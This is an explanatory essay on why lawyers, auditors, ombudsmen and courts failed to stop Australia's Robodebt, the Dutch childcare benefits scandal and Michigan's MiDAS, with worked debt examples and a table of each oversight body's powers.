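# Why no oversight body stopped Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS

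## The three schemes and the bodies that could have checked them

In Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS, government agencies wrongly reclaimed social benefits from large numbers of people or wrongly accused them of fraud. Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. The Dutch scandal (in Dutch, the *toeslagenaffaire*) arose because the tax administration pursued parents who received childcare benefit. It did so for about a decade, until late 2019. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, is software that the US state of Michigan introduced in October 2013 to administer unemployment benefit. Until August 2015 it issued findings of fraud that no official had reviewed.

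All three agencies had lawyers, a minister or governor above them, a legislature and an auditor overseeing them, and tribunals or courts that heard appeals. Australia and the Netherlands also had a privacy regulator and an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. What any of these could have noticed depends on where the fault lay, which differed between the schemes. In Australia the fault was in a calculation. In the Netherlands it was mainly a rule about how much to reclaim, which officials applied to people they already suspected. Michigan's software used much the same calculation as Australia's and then treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud.

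### Robodebt

People on Australian income support report their earnings every fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, their payment for each fortnight depends on what they actually earned in that fortnight, and falls as earnings rise. The Department of Human Services (DHS, now Services Australia) made the payments and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and the Act.

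DHS had for years compared these reports with the annual totals that employers sent to the Australian Taxation Office. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023, described the older practice in an overview. A law blog post, barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces that overview with cuts. A mismatch was then only a reason to investigate, and did not always lead to a debt. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, they required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

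In 2014 staff at DHS proposed to let the annual total count as evidence on its own. The Expenditure Review Committee of Cabinet approved the measure on 25 March 2015, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. In May the government included the measure in its budget as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. DHS was to carry out 866,857 reviews for the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later added the years up to 2017–18. Services Australia now calls the whole scheme the Income Compliance Program. The online version that opened in 2016 was called the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI).

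When the annual figure from the tax office disagreed with what a person had reported, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, gave an explanation that did not resolve the mismatch, or confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, the system used income averaging, which meant dividing the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the entire year. The system then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned the average, and treated the difference as an overpayment. DHS could add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee.

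An example, with illustrative rates, shows how a debt appears from nowhere. A woman works for half the year and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, without claiming benefit. She then loses the job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and reports, correctly, that she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including those in which she had none. Suppose that a recipient may earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls (the free area) and that the benefit then falls by 50 cents for every further dollar (the taper). Her imaginary income reduces her benefit by half of A$900, or A$450, in each fortnight on benefit:

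13 × 0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

Her true debt is zero. With the 10 per cent penalty, the demand comes to A$6,435.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and DHS had occasionally used it when the recipient agreed that it matched the facts. But people on income support are unusually likely to have uneven earnings. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that this is true of students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), DHS's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated manually. That figure counts differences of any size, so it means that averaging almost never gave the right amount, not that 95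 per cent of people owed nothing.

Many recipients never got the chance to correct the figure, although they could in principle and the scheme's defenders relied heavily on this. About 60 per cent of the people in DHS's 2015 pilots did not respond to its attempts to contact them. Letters went to addresses that were years out of date, or to online accounts that former recipients had stopped checking. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Those who did respond might need payslips from five years earlier, when DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By 27 January 2017, on DHS's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of everyone the online system had dealt with.

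DHS changed how much of the scheme was automated, but it used averaging throughout. In 2015 staff ran the process by hand, first in pilots and from 1 July in a larger programme. The online system opened to a small group in July 2016, and from September DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, intending that no officer would be involved in most cases. After a public outcry in December 2016 and January 2017, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had DHS add a manual step before it calculated any averaged debt. DHS also had to hire many temporary staff because the online part had failed. Bringing staff back into the process did little good when they used the same formula. By the Attorney-General's Department's account, DHS still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

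DHS stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, after two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and the scheme closed on 30 June 2020. Estimates of its size vary with what they count. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the government had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in debts against some 526,000 people, while the minister, Bill Shorten, said that the Federal Court case had identified 433,000 people. The Royal Commission's overview, in the version on barnoldlaw, gives refunds of A$746 million to some 381,000 people and debts of A$1.751 billion written off. Shorten described A$1.7 billion as the sum "either written off or refunded", so the A$1.751 billion may already include the refunds. The Commission put the scheme's total cost at A$971 million and its savings at A$406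 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

The Commission also heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide. The BBC news report *Robodebt* names them as Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. The Commission knew of another death that "appears to have resulted from a discrepancy letter" DHS issued in 2017, and it was confident that there had been more. It gave no total. Services Australia had no figures, and the Commission could not see how anyone would gather them reliably. It was certain, however, of the harm to the families of people "who took their own lives because of the despair the Scheme caused them". The BBC report is blunter, citing "at least three known suicides" as a result of the policy.

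### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents have been able to claim childcare benefit since 2005. The tax administration pays it in advance and settles the amount afterwards, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions. The amount depends on income, and parents pay part of the cost. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the House of Representatives of the States General, examines what went wrong. Until 2011 the tax administration had an inadequate computer system and could check claims only after it had paid them, sometimes up to five years later, so honest parents risked late corrections. Paying before checking also made fraud easier, and in the spring of 2013 the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits.

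The government responded by giving the tax administration €25 million for more checks, on condition that it recover the same sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. Its benefits department worked to that target until 2019. In the summer of 2013 the tax administration also set up a team known as CAF to find the organisers of large-scale fraud. In practice, CAF's investigations of childcare organisations led to action against the parents who used them.

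The all-or-nothing rule, which caused most of the financial damage, was older than CAF. When the tax administration found an error or inconsistency, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, it set the benefit for the entire year at zero and reclaimed everything, even though the money had usually gone to the childcare provider already. The statute did not explicitly require this rule. The tax administration had chosen a strict reading of the law, and the courts accepted it.

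Suppose that a family's childcare costs €11,000 in a year, that its benefit is €10,000 and that it has to pay the remaining €1,000 itself. The parents can prove that they paid €10,800. For the last €200 they have no receipt. Under the all-or-nothing rule they owe the state €10,000. A proportional rule would keep the benefit at the same share of the proven costs:

€10,000 × (€10,800 ÷ €11,000) ≈ €9,818

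They would then repay about €182, or about 1.8% of the amount. The disproportion hurt the poorest families most, because they received the largest benefits and so faced the largest repayment demands.

Two further practices decided who got such a demand and how they had to pay it. Officials called one of them "80/20". If the tax administration suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, it stopped the benefits of all the parents there, sometimes without warning, and then checked every one of them, expecting to find something. Officials assumed that 80 per cent of the group were in the wrong and 20 per cent were in order. According to the House of Representatives of the States General, no figures supported this assumption. In 2015 senior officials listed the effect on the 20 per cent as a "dilemma" to raise with politicians, but the item later disappeared from their list of actions. CAF 11,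 the case that eventually exposed the practice, concerned 232 families. The investigators in that case had concluded, after consulting prosecutors, that they had no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the tax administration checked the parents anyway.

The other practice was labelling debts as the result of "malice or gross negligence". Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a personal repayment plan based on their means, but they lost that option if an official applied this label. They then had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in the example above. Those who could not pay risked having bailiffs seize their car or force the sale of their house. Officials rejected around two thirds of applications for personal plans on this ground, in many cases without a second assessor. A common reason for the label was that parents had been late in reporting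 that their childcare had stopped.

None of this required a computer to make the decision. The tax administration used automation to select applications for review. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to flag suspect ones based on several dozen indicators. Staff then examined those by hand and could ask for more documents. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority later judged discriminatory. The model therefore unfairly influenced whom officials examined, but it did not set the repayment at €10,000, stop the benefits of a whole group or apply the label of malice. Those three practices would have remained even if an auditor had reviewed the model alone and had every fault in it removed.

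The all-or-nothing rule lasted until 2019. On 9 October the responsible state secretaries (junior ministers) decided to work out a proportional rule. Two weeks later the highest court for benefit cases stopped supporting the old one, and the new rule took effect on 25 December. The Dutch compensation programme has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, far more than were in the CAF 11 group.

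### MiDAS

Michigan built MiDAS after a severe recession. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and in 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. So the agency had reasons to want both savings and stricter enforcement. It began developing the software with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling in a lawsuit over the system, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

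MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wage reports that employers filed every quarter. If an employer had paid someone in a quarter in which that person also drew benefit, the software flagged the case as possible fraud and sent the claimant a questionnaire. It then applied a logic tree, a fixed sequence of branching rules. Under two of those rules, according to the text of the appeal ruling on FindLaw, the software made a finding of fraud if the claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain of its multiple-choice answers. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as designed to find discrepancies, determine fraud automatically and carry out collection, including by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages (taking money directly from a person's pay).

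Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged income. The agency asked employers to itemise a claimant's earnings for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. If an employer had not done so, the software divided the quarterly total equally among the weeks. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called this an "income-spreading" formula. According to the court, the agency then found claimants guilty of fraud if they had drawn benefits in any week of the quarter, though it had no evidence of what they had earned that week.

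Consider a man who earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, $6,500 in total. His employer then lays him off, and he draws benefit of $300 a week for the remaining eight weeks, $2,400 in total. His employer reports the $6,500 as a single sum. Spread over 13 weeks, it becomes $500 a week, so that he seems to have had a job during all eight weeks of his claim and to have concealed it. The questionnaire goes to an online account that he no longer looks at. If weekly earnings of $500 rule out any benefit, the software treats the whole $2,400 as an overpayment. The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment:

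$2,400 + (4 × $2,400) = $12,000

Interest at 12 per cent a year on the overpayment alone would add $288 for every year it went unpaid. As in the Australian example, he never owed anything.

The shorter averaging period made MiDAS somewhat less error-prone than Robodebt. Averaging wages over a quarter causes errors only when someone both worked and claimed in that quarter, whereas averaging over a year assigns income to every month. But people commonly claim unemployment benefit in the same quarter they lose a job, and the consequence of an error was much worse under MiDAS. An Australian with an averaged debt faced a demand for money and a 10 per cent penalty, while the man in Michigan faced a finding of fraud. In ordinary usage, that means he had lied on purpose, which neither an average nor an unreturned form is evidence of. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public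 collection of failures of automated systems, Michigan's penalties were the highest in the United States, and the system MiDAS replaced had sent adequate notices and questions to people under suspicion.

MiDAS was the most fully automated of the three schemes, since its software could take a case from the first mismatch to the seizure of a tax refund. According to Carr, who cites an error rate of 93 per cent, it wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. When lawyers began to contest the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. The agency switched off automatic decisions in August 2015. The state later repaid money it had taken, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

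### What each body could do

People who spotted one of these faults could do only what their formal powers allowed. The weakest of these is the power to advise. DSS's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and DHS went ahead. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended in 2004 that the new benefits law include a hardship clause so that the tax administration could depart from the rules in extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the cabinet left the clause out because it reasoned that the tax administration had so many benefits to pay that it ought to operate like a machine.

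Auditors and ombudsmen can choose what to investigate (ombudsmen call this an own-motion investigation), demand documents and publish recommendations, but the agency can reject those recommendations. The power to demand documents is also limited if the agency does not cooperate, because investigators have to know what to ask for. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) evidently thought the Commonwealth Ombudsman's powers had been inadequate. It recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and an additional power to obtain information, modelled on one held by the Auditor-General. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects and their fairness.

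A tribunal's decision binds only in the case before it. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) cancelled Robodebts because averaging did not prove a debt, but the tribunal could not order DHS to treat other people differently. Its first-level decisions were also not published, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. A higher court can settle the law for everyone, including in the government's favour. For most of the 2010s, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule, and the tax administration took the rulings as confirmation that its approach was right.

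Of the outside bodies, privacy regulators come closest to being able to stop a practice on their own initiative, but only where it breaks the rules on personal data. Michigan had neither a privacy regulator nor a general ombudsman. In all three cases, the ministers and agency heads responsible for the scheme could halt it most simply, because they needed no one else's finding before they acted.

The table shows the general position while the schemes were running. "Own files" means ministers and agencies could call for any record they already held.

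| Country | Body | Advise | Recommend | Compel evidence | Overturn one decision | Halt the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Lawyers in DHS and DSS, Australian Government Solicitor, Solicitor-General | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Australia | Ministers, DHS and DSS | No | No | Own files | Yes, by internal review | Yes |
| Australia | Parliament and its committees | No | Yes | Yes | No | By changing the law |
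| Australia | Australian National Audit Office | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Privacy complaints only | Only unlawful handling of personal data |
| Australia | Commonwealth Ombudsman | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | Federal Court | No | No | Yes | Yes | By ruling the practice unlawful |
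| Netherlands | State Advocate (the government's outside lawyer) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | Council of State, advisory division | Yes, on bills | No | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | Ministers and the tax administration | No | No | Own files | Yes, on objection | Yes |
| Netherlands | House of Representatives | No | Yes | Yes, by formal inquiry | No | By changing the law, with the Senate |
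| Netherlands | Netherlands Court of Audit | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | Dutch Data Protection Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only unlawful processing of personal data |
| Netherlands | National Ombudsman | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | District courts and the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State | No | No | Yes | Yes | By ruling the practice unlawful |
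| Michigan | Attorney General | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Michigan | Governor and UIA | No | No | Own files | Yes, by redetermination | Yes |
| Michigan | Legislature | No | Yes | Yes | No | By changing the law |
| Michigan | Auditor General | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Michigan | Administrative law judges and the state's appeal commission | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michigan | State and federal courts | No | No | Yes | Yes | By ruling or injunction |

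## Checking that a scheme is lawful: the government's own lawyers

Government lawyers can only advise, but they usually see a scheme before any outsider does, while it is still easy to change. In Australia they found the legal flaw in Robodebt in 2014, before the scheme began, but it still raised debts for more than four years. In 2017 a lawyer in the Dutch tax administration reached an equally blunt conclusion about CAF 11, and her managers did not act on it. In Michigan the public record does not show whether any lawyer examined the automated fraud findings before the software went live.

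### What has to be proved, and by whom

A lawyer checking a scheme that reclaims benefits must ask what the statute requires to be proved, who must prove it, and whether the agency's method proves it.

Whether Robodebt was lawful depended first on the Social Security Act. Entitlement under the Act depended on earnings in each fortnight, so DHS had to show what someone had earned in the particular fortnights for which it wanted money back. The tax office's annual total could not show this. The woman in the earlier example earned A$26,000 before she claimed anything, so she owes nothing. If she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, she would owe A$5,850, but her annual total would be the same.

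DHS's lawyers were wrong mainly about who had to prove the debt. They argued that an official may decide on the best evidence available, and so could use a recipient's averaged income if the recipient sent nothing in. This resembles a real legal principle, explained by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that an official ordinarily has no duty to look for evidence and may decide on what is already in the file. A department can therefore refuse a new claim that the applicant has not supported. But to cut a benefit, the official needs material that rationally shows the person was not entitled to the money, and a recipient's failure to answer a letter does not show that.

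The Royal Commission took the same view, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of its report. "Best available evidence" has no special legal status, and the evidence must be capable of supporting the decision. DHS's claim that it used averaging only as a "last resort" did not help its case, because an average that does not prove a debt at the start of an inquiry still does not prove one after the recipient fails to reply. DHS could also have obtained better evidence, since it had the power to compel employers and banks to hand over records.

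### The advice of 2014 and the proposal of 2015

DSS first sought legal advice on the scheme in 2014, when DHS proposed it. DSS's own lawyers correctly advised that using averages to work out entitlement might not be consistent with the legislation. Their wording was cautious, but Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen" and that the proposal had to change substantially, the broadcaster SBS reported.

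DSS should have given the advice to DHS but did not. The Legal Services Directions, which govern how Australian government agencies obtain and use legal advice, require an agency to take reasonable steps to share advice that it considers likely to be significant to another agency. DHS did learn the conclusion. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes a 2015 brief which recorded DSS's advice that "legislative change would also be needed". But a conclusion is easier to negotiate away when the reasoning is missing, and the reasoning would have shown DHS that giving people a chance to correct the figures did not fix the legal problem.

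The objection disappeared within weeks. The NACC found that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for the proposal, told two DSS officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. The NACC judged this corrupt conduct. The proposal that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objection.

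DHS had a large legal division, but the staff who designed the scheme did not properly involve it in developing the proposal or approving the text. The NACC lists this among the causes of Withnell's conduct, along with a rushed timetable and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. In April 2015, a month after the committee had approved the measure, DHS asked Emma Kate McGuirk, an official who dealt with the income test, for policy advice. She supported averaging as a last resort, provided recipients could first declare their earnings for each fortnight. The email asking for her advice had clearly indicated that DHS meant to use averaging as more than a last resort.

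That was a policy view, and no legal opinion followed it. On 6 January 2017, eighteen months after the larger programme began, DHS still had no internal or external advice on whether Robodebt's use of averaging was lawful.

### Two departments look for cover in 2017

DHS's acting secretary, the official then heading the department, asked for such advice on that day, as press accounts of false debts multiplied. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel, drafted a note with some arguments for averaging and a recommendation to get an outside opinion. His colleagues prepared instructions for the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), the government's central legal practice, and found a lawyer there who was ready to advise. Later versions of the note called the arguments "reasonable" and omitted the recommendation. At a hearing in 2023, Commissioner Holmes described the department's advice on averaging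 as "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

The instructions never went to AGS. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, had told staff to stop working on the request because she feared that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was opening an investigation, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. The NACC later concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

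Outside advice came up again two weeks later. On Saturday 21 January, Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of Robodebt, asked the lawyers for something quickly in response to press reports of a possible class action. She doubted that DHS needed formal external advice yet and did not want to "scare the horses". Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, replied that evening that no existing advice covered the whole process and that DHS could consider getting some. On Monday she emailed Jonathan Hutson, the deputy secretary responsible for legal services, to recommend getting such advice, and listed seven possible legal issues. The second was what legal sign-off, if any, DHS had obtained before launch, and the fourth was whether averaging was lawful when DHS had no other information about income.

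Golightly decided against the review. When asked years later what had become of the recommendation, Hutson thought it very realistic that the issue had disappeared "into the ether". According to Reidy, a lawyer writing for the Queensland Law Society, counsel at the Royal Commission argued that DHS lawyers knew the secretary would shout them down if they opposed her position, and that anyone giving advice there "really had to be prepared to resign". That was an advocate's submission, but DHS lawyers also testified that the department's culture discouraged them from acting independently.

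Meanwhile, DSS was preparing legal advice that reversed its first. On 16 January its officials met the Ombudsman's staff. Two days later McGuirk, by then working on the DSS side of the matter, asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice, for a further opinion. Pulford wrote that averaged tax data could justify raising a debt as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it was wrong, and that McGuirk had put pressure on her. It did not find that McGuirk had dictated the answer. It considered the likely motive to be the Ombudsman's investigation and a perceived need to justify continuing the scheme.

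DSS now held two incompatible legal opinions. An official asked Pulford to explain why they "appear different but don't contradict each other". DSS at first withheld the earlier opinion from the Ombudsman.

First the Ombudsman and then DHS took reassurance from DSS's favourable new advice, which a lawyer had written under pressure after the Ombudsman began asking questions. DSS's secretary, Finn Pratt, told the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme met legislative requirements. He did not know of the 2014 advice and made no inquiries. The Ombudsman gave his letter substantial weight and printed it in the report of April 2017. At DHS, Musolino took the report and the attached letter to show that someone had examined and settled the legal question.

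Outside criticism did not change DHS's position, although DHS heard it in detail. On 20 July 2017 Peter Hanks QC, a leading barrister, gave the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. He argued that averaging did not fit the Act's provisions on debts, that the law did not oblige recipients to disprove a debt, and that someone should test the matter in the Federal Court. DHS had registered nine officers for the conference. One was Maris Stipnieks, who headed the legal branch that advised on debt recovery and emailed Musolino a running account of the speech. Musolino told Campbell that evening that none of the criticisms were new and that the media team was monitoring the response. Stipnieks's branch reported that it was considering Hanks's points, but Stipnieks could not later recall any result.

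### How advice stayed in draft

By 2018 some DSS officials doubted the scheme. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had worried about its legality since early 2017, but her superiors had refused her request to seek an outside opinion. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, agreed to get one. The law firm Clayton Utz emailed its draft advice on 14 August. As The Canberra Times reported, the firm advised that DHS could not lawfully use annual tax data to calculate average fortnightly earnings and issue debt notices automatically.

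DSS paid the firm's bill and never asked for a final version. Essex agreed in September that staff should prepare a submission to the minister, but she did not make sure it was completed. Lumley put all the legal advice on Robodebt in a folder, gave it to Essex, and in December asked again what was happening. Essex later said she had told two senior colleagues about the draft. Both denied it, and the Royal Commission believed them. Campbell, who had moved from DHS to head DSS, said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

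Two duties should have led to wider disclosure of the draft. Agencies had to share significant advice with other agencies, in this case DHS, and report significant legal issues to the Attorney-General or the Office of Legal Services Coordination (OLSC), a unit in the Attorney-General's Department that oversees how agencies use lawyers. Draft advice does not seem to have been exempt from either duty. The Royal Commission listed the Clayton Utz draft, and a later draft from AGS, among the significant advice that agencies had failed to disclose.

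Draft status made the duties easy to overlook. Legal units in Australian public service departments commonly let the officials who had asked for an advice decide what to do with it. Until those officials asked for a final version, the draft could stay with a handful of people, and nobody had to brief the secretary, judge whether another agency needed it, or record a reason for doing nothing. Officials could therefore leave an unwelcome opinion unfinished without having to reject it. To prevent this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted to give departments three months to either finalise a draft or document why they would not.

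### Why the Office of Legal Services Coordination did not intervene

In the first week of January 2017, the OLSC asked DHS whether Robodebt raised a significant issue that DHS ought to report. By 13 January its staff had formed a preliminary view that it did, and they drafted an email asking DHS for a draft report. Sara Samios, the official who was to send the email, instead telephoned Musolino some time after 20 January. Samios told the Royal Commission that Musolino had said there were no legal issues and nothing to report. The OLSC then kept what it called a "watching brief" on media coverage and did not approach DHS about the scheme again for more than two years.

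The evidence about the call is thin. Samios made no note of it. Musolino did not remember it and said she would have passed such a question to her litigation branch. The Royal Commission accepted Samios's account, but the NACC thought it "at best possible" that the conversation had happened and impossible to know what was said.

Whichever is right, the OLSC did little in large part because it had no power to investigate or compel a report, and saw its job as helping agencies to comply. It also asked only DHS. DSS was responsible for the Act and held the 2014 advice, so its lawyers would have found it hard to reply that there was no issue. The Royal Commission observed that an email confirming the call would have taken two minutes and would at least have made Musolino put her view in writing. The Commission thought the scheme might have ended sooner if DHS had reported the issue in early 2017,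 but acknowledged that DHS might have given the same answer if pressed further.

### The Solicitor-General's opinion

DHS received a legal opinion it could not ignore only after it was sued. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a former recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. DHS asked AGS about its chances of winning and received draft advice on 27 March. AGS thought Masterton had a good chance of winning on the issue of averaging. It recommended that DHS get advice from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. The Solicitor-General is the Australian government's most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General.

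DHS took five months to deliver the brief. The opinion arrived on 24 September 2019 and confirmed that the averaging process did not comply with social security law. DSS's lawyers had first given much the same answer almost five years earlier. Musolino gave the opinion to the secretary, by then Renée Leon, the day it arrived. But Leon did not tell the minister until 29 October, and DSS did not receive the opinion until 7 November. The Royal Commission thought her hesitation might partly reflect a culture in both departments that discouraged people from passing on bad news, and did not suggest bad faith.

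### Was the chief counsel dishonest?

Musolino was the lawyer best placed to get the question of the scheme's lawfulness resolved between 2017 and 2019, and the two inquiries disagree about why she did not. The Royal Commission found that in 2017 she dishonestly held back proper advice because she expected executives not to want it. It reasoned that by late January she must have known the arguments for averaging were weak, because her own staff had struggled to find any good ones and Glyn Fiveash, another DHS lawyer, had sent her a short note that in effect treated the department's position as untenable.

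The second finding concerned Musolino's advice to Leon in 2018. A tribunal had sent back debts of A$9,342 that DHS had raised against a man who had worked for eight employers. DHS recalculated them at A$551.19, about 6 per cent of the original. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that DHS had not, because it had decided on the information it had at the time, and that averaging was "defensible and reasonable", though easier to overturn when someone produced actual records. When Leon later asked whether the programme had a sound legal basis, Musolino said a long-standing principle allowed officials to rely on the best available evidence, but no such principle exists. The Royal Commission concluded that she knew this and had overstated the case because she feared exposing her earlier silence.

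The NACC was not satisfied that she had been dishonest in either year and found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. She had recommended a full legal review in writing. She was not a specialist in social security law and relied on Stipnieks's branch, which had drafted both the reply to Leon and the supposed principle and never told her that the arguments were weak. In June 2018 she proposed inviting the Ombudsman back, partly to confirm that the system was legal, which she is unlikely to have done if she was hiding its illegality. But the NACC accepted that she had probably been afraid to give Golightly unwelcome advice, and inferred that this was why her recommendation went only to Hutson.

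These conclusions conflict less than they seem. The NACC was deciding whether Musolino had been dishonest, and it expressly left open whether she had done her job with enough skill and care. She accepted the Royal Commission's criticism that she had failed to set up a system for tracking the legal points in tribunal decisions. The NACC's version is arguably more troubling for anyone who has to design a legal check. If it is right, the department's top lawyer sincerely believed that an unlawful scheme was lawful because her specialists, DSS and the Ombudsman all seemed to endorse it, and a more honest chief counsel might have done no better.

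### The Palmen memo

The Dutch tax administration also had a clear legal warning on file. In March 2017 the highest court for benefit cases ruled against it in the case of a CAF 11 parent whose benefit it had stopped. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, then wrote a memo on what the ruling meant for the other families. She concluded that the department had acted reprehensibly (*laakbaar*) in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents.

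She was asking the same question that DSS's lawyers had asked about averaging. Suspicion of a childcare organisation did not show that any particular parent had been overpaid. Her advice came too late to prevent the harm, which had begun in 2014 in CAF 11, but early enough to shorten it by more than two years.

Palmen sent the memo to members of the benefits department's management team. They did not follow its advice, and she later told the House of Representatives' committee that she had played no further part in the case. No rule required her managers to answer her in writing or pass the memo to the ministry's lawyers. The memo reached senior officials at the Ministry of Finance in mid-2019, but the House did not learn of it until the autumn of 2020, around the time its committee questioned her in public. By then the government had already conceded that it had wronged the CAF 11 parents.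 In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible for the compensation programme.

Her memo concerned CAF 11 and did not challenge the all-or-nothing rule. A lawyer who challenged that rule in 2017 would have faced many judgments upholding it.

### What Michigan law required

Michigan's Employment Security Act allowed fraud penalties only against people who had knowingly made a false statement, or had knowingly and wilfully concealed a material fact with intent to defraud. The agency therefore had to prove a state of mind as well as an overpayment. The due process clause of the US Constitution also entitles people to notice and a chance to be heard before a state takes their property. The federal Social Security Act requires state unemployment agencies, as a condition of funding, to use methods reasonably calculated to pay benefits in full when due and to offer a fair hearing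 to people refused benefits.

MiDAS failed this test more plainly than Robodebt failed the Australian one, because neither averaged wages nor an unreturned questionnaire proves intent. In October 2015, two months after Michigan switched off the automatic findings, the US Department of Labor told all states that they could not decide someone had been overpaid from a computer match alone and had to investigate first.

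It is not known whether anyone told Michigan's agency this before October 2013. The agency could consult the state Attorney General's lawyers. No published legal opinion on the logic tree from before the launch has come to light, though an unpublished one may exist. If a lawyer reviewed the rules, they either missed the requirement of intent or failed to persuade the agency.

### An independent opinion before approval

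The NACC suggested that before a budget measure like Robodebt goes to the Expenditure Review Committee, a competent independent lawyer should have to give a formal written opinion that it complies with the law, and that this opinion should be attached to the papers ministers receive. This is stricter than the Royal Commission's proposals, under which departments must attach whatever advice exists. The NACC thought it very likely that, with competent independent advice, the committee would have approved Robodebt only with a change in the law, if at all. Anna Fredericks, one of the DSS lawyers who handled the Clayton Utz advice, told the Royal Commission that independent advice could have led to the scheme being stopped.

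They are probably right, but only if the outside lawyer's opinion had been based on the method itself: the formula, the letters, a worked example of a person with uneven earnings, and what the system would do if nobody replied. In early 2015 DHS was telling DSS that the scheme would not use averaging, and the Cabinet paper said that the way of assessing income would not change. An outside lawyer who had been given only that paper might well have approved the scheme. DHS would also have needed a fresh opinion when it moved from manual reviews to the online system in 2016.

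In Michigan, an opinion of this kind would have had a good chance of working, because the rule that treated an unreturned form as fraud was written down and contradicted the statute on its face. But MiDAS was a software project, and a lawyer who saw only the budget request or the contract would have had no reason to ask about the rule. The agency would have needed an opinion on the decision rules themselves before it switched them on.

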